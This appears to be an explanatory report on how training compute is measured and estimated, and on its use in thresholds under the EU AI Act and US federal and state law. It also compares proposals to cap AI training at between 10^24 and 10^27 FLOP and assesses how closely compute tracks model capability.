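# Training compute as a measure of AI capability in proposals to cap AI

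## What is training compute, and which laws draw lines with it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The totals that matter most in law so far are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Since 2023 the European Union, the United States federal government and two American states have used such totals to decide which AI models fall under special rules. Some proposals would go further and forbid any training run above a set total, to hold AI below a chosen level of capability. Whether that could work depends on how well training compute indicates what a model can do.

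### Operations, rates and stages of training

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American laws also count integer operations, presumably so that developers can't avoid the laws by switching number formats.

A total number of operations (FLOP) is easy to confuse with a rate in operations per second (FLOP/s), partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer. The legal thresholds discussed here apply to the total.

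Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the longest, the model learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents. Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and reinforcement learning (in which the developer rewards good outputs). Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach reasoning and agent work. Running the finished model also takes computation, known as inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can require more computation for inference in total than it took to train.

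The legal thresholds are precise numbers, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for which of these stages count as "training compute". It adds that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out trial runs and post-training. The article describes post-training as using far less compute than pretraining, but that judgement is now outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, already reported that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened as gains came increasingly from other stages. The AI Act uses a wider, "cumulative" total, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces).

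### Estimating the total

For pretraining there is a simple estimate that needs only two facts about a model:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, summed over two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about 4 operations, twice as many, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the inputs to each layer and that layer's parameters.

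Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published both its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.6 trillion).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times 10^25 and a little over a third of 10^26. By the same arithmetic, the run passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of its data, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

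The formula 6ND is an approximation that leaves out the extra computation needed to relate each token to the others in a long text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N has to be the number in use, which can be far smaller than the advertised size. The formula also covers only one training run, so post-training and discarded experiments have to be counted separately.

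Erben and colleagues call this the parameter-based approach and compare it with a hardware-based one, which calculates compute from the chips' speed and running time. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second each, about that of Nvidia's H100, would together do 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s if training kept them at 40% of that speed. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. An outsider can apply 6ND to any model whose size and amount of training data are public, but leading developers now rarely publish either, so a regulator would probably depend on hardware records from the developer or its cloud provider.

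### Triggers and caps

A line in training compute can serve as a trigger or as a cap. Above a trigger, a developer may still train the model but must report it, test it or secure it. A cap is an amount that no run may exceed. If a trigger at 10^25 had applied to Meta's run, the company would have had to do some reporting and testing, but the training would have gone ahead. A cap at the same amount would have stopped the run with three quarters of the data unused or, more likely, led Meta to plan a smaller model from the start.

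Every EU and US law discussed below uses a trigger, and none of them forbids a training run, whatever its size. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found the same pattern in a survey that also covered Britain's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI.

Erben and colleagues give four practical reasons for regulators to use compute for this purpose. Compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Third parties such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most money. They call compute the best proxy available before deployment, but accept that it is imperfect.

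An imperfect proxy does limited damage when crossing the threshold only triggers further requirements. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary compliance work and may be able to argue for an exemption. If a dangerous model is below it, the regulator can have other ways to reach it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute this way, as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself". A cap relies on compute much more heavily, because a model that would exceed it is never built and so can't be tested.

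Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using it to track a particular level of capability over the years, because improved methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. A cap meant to hold AI below a chosen level would use compute in the way they advise against, so their argument for triggers does not automatically support caps.

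| Line | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | In use since 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notification, risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
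| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force (October 2023 to January 2025) | Reports to the federal government |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Published safety information, incident reports |
| 10^26 operations | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosures, published risk documents, incident reports |

### The European lines

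The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Act gives no compute figure for this category, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do. According to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the category covers models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. This is a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. The duties are correspondingly light, requiring providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source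 models are exempt from the first two duties unless they also fall into the stricter class.

The stricter class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". *Article 51*, reproduced by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Erben and colleagues explain these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

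*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a provider above the 10^25 threshold may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that the model does not present a systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the case, but the legal test is still based on capability and impact.

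A provider whose model crosses the line must notify the Commission. According to the Act's recitals, cited by Pinsent Masons, providers can tell in advance that a model will cross it, because training on this scale takes considerable planning. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

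A fixed number is awkward for this purpose because the standard for "the most advanced models" keeps changing. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which it can adopt without reopening the whole law.

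The AI Act's compute threshold has not changed so far. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The consolidated text from 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers'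 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Blocking a model from the market is the closest the AI Act comes to a prohibition, and a model's training compute does not automatically trigger it.

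### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold that any government put into effect. Companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the view that a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical criteria. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

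California law still uses the 10^26 threshold. In 2024 the state's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that applied the threshold only to models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, dropped the cost condition and became law on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as a framework for "frontier models", which are foundation models (broadly trained, adaptable ones) above 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The Legislature conceded in the law's findings (*California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further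 legislation.

New York eventually adopted the same threshold as California. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, again paired 10^26 operations with $100 million of computing costs. Hochul had made her signature conditional on amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's definition of the models it covers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duties, the most significant of which apply only to "large frontier developers", who must publish a risk framework and follow it.

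It is uncertain how long the state laws will last in this form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

Little has been published about why the thresholds were set where they are. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives the clearest official explanation for 10^25 FLOP: the Act "initially" sets the threshold there to capture the most advanced models. That fits the models that existed when EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train,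 and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced the same month as the EU deal, took about 5 × 10^25. Neither company published a figure. If the estimates are right, the threshold was just below the training compute of the two best-known frontier models at the time.

Executive Order 14110 doesn't explain why it set its threshold at 10^26. No model known at the time had reached it, and GPT-4 would have needed about five times as much compute to do so. The threshold was most likely meant to make reporting start with the next generation of models. In a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the bill's author explains that the threshold limits the law to well-resourced companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The earlier $100 million conditions suggest the same aim.

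Nothing in this record ties either threshold to a particular dangerous ability. For example, nobody appears to have shown that a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon at 10^25 FLOP and not at 10^24. Both thresholds make sense relative to the models and budgets of 2023, so they become outdated as budgets grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

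The leading models of December 2026 took around 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That would be a hundred times the European threshold and ten times the American ones. The article reports a dispute over a proposed federal safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a level that only the leading models had reached in 2023. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold so far below the level of current leading models would burden small developers with rules meant for the largest.

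## Which proposals would cap AI by training compute, and how were their numbers chosen?

Caps on training compute exist only as proposals so far, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP per training run. All the proposals stem from concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Some also aim to prevent, or at least tightly control, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match people across such tasks.

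These proposals focus on training because it needs far more hardware than use does. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and they could hardly verify that a rival had deleted every copy. Barnett writes that a cap can work only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and any model that a developer can train below the cap is harmless.

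The second condition is the difficult one when choosing a number. Ideally, the cap would be below the smallest amount of compute that could produce a dangerous model. Nobody knows what that amount is, and the proposals differ mainly in how they deal with that uncertainty.

### Caps at 10^24 FLOP

One early proposal is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

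The ban covers possession and use as well as development. GPT-4 was already on sale by then and far above the limit, so the treaty as worded would have outlawed it. A separate clause forbids human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. Miotti gives no reason for choosing 10^24. The draft calls both thresholds imperfect proxies that will need to fall as methods improve. States would review them at least once a year, and a new international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

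Four researchers at Barnett's institute, including Barnett, proposed the same number two years later in a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes GPT-3, would need approval in advance. Their developers would have to give inspectors access to their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

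The agreement also caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a limit aimed at models that predate it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have openly released weights (the trained parameters), so governments could not realistically stop people from using them, but they could still stop anyone from improving them with a large amount of extra training. Unlike Miotti's treaty, this agreement lets people keep using the models they already have.

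Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because such a system might quickly reach superintelligence on its own. The cap therefore also has to exclude AI well short of superintelligence.

The coalition's technical body could propose new thresholds. If delay posed a security risk, its director could change them at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block a lasting change, including a reduction that the technical staff thought urgent.

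### Why the cap is below models that already existed

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, after about 30% of its data. The model uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The run would have reached the cap after about 4.5 trillion tokens.

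The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest explanation of the proposal's cap. It says that even the leading models of the time, which had used far more compute than DeepSeek-V3, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The proposal sets the cap lower partly to allow for delay. The paper assumes that the agreement would take effect in one to two years, and cites research that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the agreement's first day would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the paper was written.

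That range includes DeepSeek-V3 and two other models that the paper describes as near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). So by the time the cap applied, it would have allowed new models about as good as these, even though it looks like a step backwards. The paper also mentions more recent data suggesting that the true rate is much faster than threefold, in which case the cap would allow even better models.

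They would also rather set the cap too low and lose benefits, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts could be very large, than set it too high and risk harm that nobody can undo. They don't know how far beyond the frontier the danger begins, and they had some reason to think it might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies.

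The reasoning for the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is more practical. A training run of that size would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models of this scale have so far appeared harmless.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in service.

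### Caps at 10^27 FLOP

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training, including the compute used to prepare training data. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, though the essay is not the institute's official position. It would also limit the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 H100s, to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to control. Developers would have to report models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s.

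Aguirre expects less of a compute cap than Scher and colleagues do. The cap is mainly meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society "unless it is quite low". For AGI, Aguirre relies on other rules. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, and would eventually need licences that depended on evidence of safety.

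Aguirre explains the number only in a footnote. He writes that 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025, and that a larger or smaller figure might prove justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute. If EconoTimes is right that the leading models of December 2026 were trained with around 10^27 FLOP, the cap would now affect the next generation of models.

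An international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers offered something like provable guarantees of safety. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and accepts that a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

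Miotti and colleagues (2025) make the other proposal at this level in *A Narrow Path*. They sought a response to the risk of human extinction from AI that would hold for at least 20 years. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, says it is more centralised, with a single international body in charge of all frontier development, and would need even more political will.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and gives figures for four of them. It lists *A Narrow Path* as proposing a ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s, and a licensing regime from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. If the FLOP/s limit covers the machines used for training, it could matter more than the 10^27 FLOP cap, since a cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s would need just over three years to perform 10^27 operations.

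The comparison gives no reasons for these figures. It is surprising that this plan's cap is a thousand times higher than the 10^24 cap in the 2023 treaty, because Miotti, the plan's lead author, also wrote the treaty, and the treaty's thresholds were expected to fall as methods improved. The two aren't equivalent, since the later plan adds speed limits and requires licences well below the cap. Even so, methods were becoming more efficient in those years, so a cap tied to a fixed level of capability should have fallen.

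### The figure of 10^25 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten also list a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP, which they attribute to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). To prevent the development of uncontrollably powerful AI, that paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply that would let governments halt training above a chosen amount of compute.

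The original is less definite than the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite, and describe it as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, so it would not itself be a cap. They do want hard limits, including hardware that halts a run before it exceeds its allowance, but they leave it to a governing body to define the allowance. As the original is worded, 10^25 is closer to a placeholder, though the table may reflect what the team had in mind, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

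Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene an expert panel on revising the compute threshold and let regulators change it quickly, much as the AI Act does.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

| Proposal | Cap on training | Lower line | What the cap is meant to prevent | Basis for the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP: regulation | Human-level AI and superintelligence | No reason given for the figure |
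| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring | Superintelligence, and AI that could automate AI research | Slightly below near-frontier models of 2025, as a precaution |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: reporting | Superintelligence | Above any model trained by March 2025 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP: licence | Human extinction from AI, for at least 20 years | Not given in the comparison |
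| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | None | Uncontrollably powerful AI | Taken from other proposals |

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of the time when it was released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice that amount, and Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of it. Measured this way, nearly all of the gap between the two caps comes from Scher and colleagues' decision to set theirs below the largest existing models.

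How much of that factor of 500 allows for better methods depends on how fast they improve. At a threefold gain each year, two years of delay would account for a factor of nine, leaving a factor of about 55 as pure precaution. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at about 22-fold, two years would account for the whole 500. Neither proposal contains this calculation, but it suggests that the margin in the stricter cap could be anything from very large to nonexistent.

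Different goals explain some of the gap, though less than one might expect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly wants to stop superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and Aguirre wants much the same. The institute also considered trying to freeze AI where it is, which might suit someone worried about job losses and is what a cap below existing models looks like. The two proposals differ more in how much they rely on the cap. Aguirre has liability and licensing rules to deal with dangerous models that fall short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues rely on the cap, together with restrictions on research, to keep such models from being built. That is a good reason for a lower cap, but nobody can say how much lower, because nobody knows how much compute separates an automated researcher from a superintelligence.

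Different guesses about how compute translates into capability seem to explain the least about why the caps differ. Neither side estimates how much compute superintelligence would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls its cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence, given the methods and data available when the agreement begins. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is the same gamble with a thousand times more compute. Aguirre thinks a hard cap can "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence. This implies some confidence that 10^27 FLOP is not enough, but Aguirre doesn't explain the basis for it.

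Political feasibility probably matters too, although the proposals don't include it among the reasons for their numbers. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have required any developer to give anything up in March 2025. At late 2025 prices, a training run of that size would cost about a billion dollars, while a run of 10^24 FLOP cost only around a million, so a cap at 10^24 would restrict many companies and universities.

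A low cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but less than three days to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach 10^24 in about a month, and even 100 chips, which would fit in a 12-metre container, could reach it in under ten months.

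To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That many would need two years at full speed to reach the cap. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, and that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the numbers.

### Does any cap rest on a measured capability?

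Miotti's treaty, Scher and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues give their figures without deriving them from a measured capability. Koopmanschap and Barten report no such derivation for *A Narrow Path* either. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they say that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

To derive a cap, someone would have to choose a dangerous ability, find a test for it, work out how test scores rise with training compute, and read off the amount of compute at which the ability appears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that it couldn't do this because the best-known scaling laws relate compute to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and you can't tell from the loss what a model can do in the world. Researchers can try to relate loss or compute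 to benchmark scores instead, but it is notoriously hard to make benchmarks that reflect real ability.

Scaling laws also depend on methods and data staying the same, and in 2025 both were improving rapidly. The institute thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped that improvement. But governments would need a number for the first cap before the halt began.

Scher and colleagues treat the performance of the best models of mid-2025 as a guide to how much compute appears safe with the methods of that time. This evidence can show that a given amount of compute has not yet produced a dangerous model, but not where the danger begins. If the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous, as Scher and colleagues believed, the same evidence would have supported a cap of 10^26 just as well. They chose 10^24 to leave a large margin.

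Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to giving capability measurement a formal role. They would use a broad set of capability tests to adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before, and would keep a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They would not use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when to pause, because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Regulators would still have to decide which level of performance was too dangerous to allow, and the paper does not specify which tests they should use.

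## How closely does training compute track capability among models of the same period?

Training compute tracks capability closely when one developer trains models of different sizes by the same method, but much more loosely when developers use different methods. This section compares models from the same period because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, which is a separate weakness of fixed limits.

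### From compute to loss

The original evidence for using compute as a proxy comes from scaling laws, equations that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of its training data. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

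Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

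Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can afford a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction makes no difference, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With the best split, then, the second and third terms stay in a constant ratio and shrink together as compute grows. Substituting this back into C ≈ 6ND shows that both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the fitted values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15:

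L − E ∝ C^−0.15

The left side is the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, and a hundred times cuts it roughly in half.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and found two mistakes in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values (E = 1.82, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) give an exponent of about 0.18, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. They also imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 under the original constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the method as widely used.

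The corrected equation gives these losses for a run with the best split:

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.04 | 1.86 |

The two main levels proposed for a cap, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand in compute but by only about 5% in predicted loss. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the equation, and its constants apply to the data and methods of 2022. Even so, they show that loss changes little over the range of compute relevant to a cap.

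Compute is a good guide to loss only if the developer divides it well between parameters and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues showed this with two Google DeepMind models that took nearly the same compute to train, between 5 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, and it scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. By the corrected equation, a well-divided run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

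Developers also depart from the best split on purpose. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is optimal under the equation, because a small model costs less to run. Training such a model takes more compute than is needed to reach the same loss, so its compute total overstates its capability.

### From loss to test scores

A cap is meant to limit what models can do, and loss is only a rough guide to that. Heim and Koessler (2024), then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, review the evidence in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling. On other tasks, scores seemed to jump suddenly while the loss fell smoothly.

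Some jumps may come from the way tests are marked. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% then more than triples the share of such problems it solves, from about 11% to about 35%.

Meta therefore forecast Llama 3's scores in two stages. It used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict the score. A developer can do this for its own models, with its own data and a known test, but a regulator setting a cap would have to do it for every developer, including for abilities that have no good test.

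Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, avoids some of the quirks of individual tests. Epoch AI says general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Because newer models also tend to be larger, a correlation across several years can't show how much compute matters at a given time. The index also represents some abilities better than others. Its correlation with individual benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but falls as low as 0.46.

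The larger obstacle is missing data, because Epoch AI has much less information on compute for closed models, especially recent ones. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but had to leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, for lack of a compute estimate. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the models a cap would be most likely to affect.

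### The spread at equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest to holding time fixed. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, whose abilities depend heavily on later stages of training and on compute used while answering. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, came from training compute, the release period, the developer and the individual model.

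Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. Release period explained 3% to 10%, depending on the sample, and differences between developers explained 14% to 34%. Another 32% to 47% was specific to individual models, and the data did not explain it.

On average, ten times as much training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. But models differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the major developers, adjusting for who made each model and when. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score. On a test of hard competition mathematics, the factor was 186.

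These factors probably exaggerate the real differences in method, because they also include errors in the compute figures and some developers may have tuned a model towards the test. But even a quarter of the smaller factor would mean a tenfold spread.

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which seems hard to reconcile with the 32% figure. The higher figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models. The two main examples are Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and GPT-4.5, from 2025. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is about 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's, and over a range that wide, compute outweighs almost everything else. The result is of little use for comparing two models from the same year with similar training compute, which is the comparison that matters near a cap.

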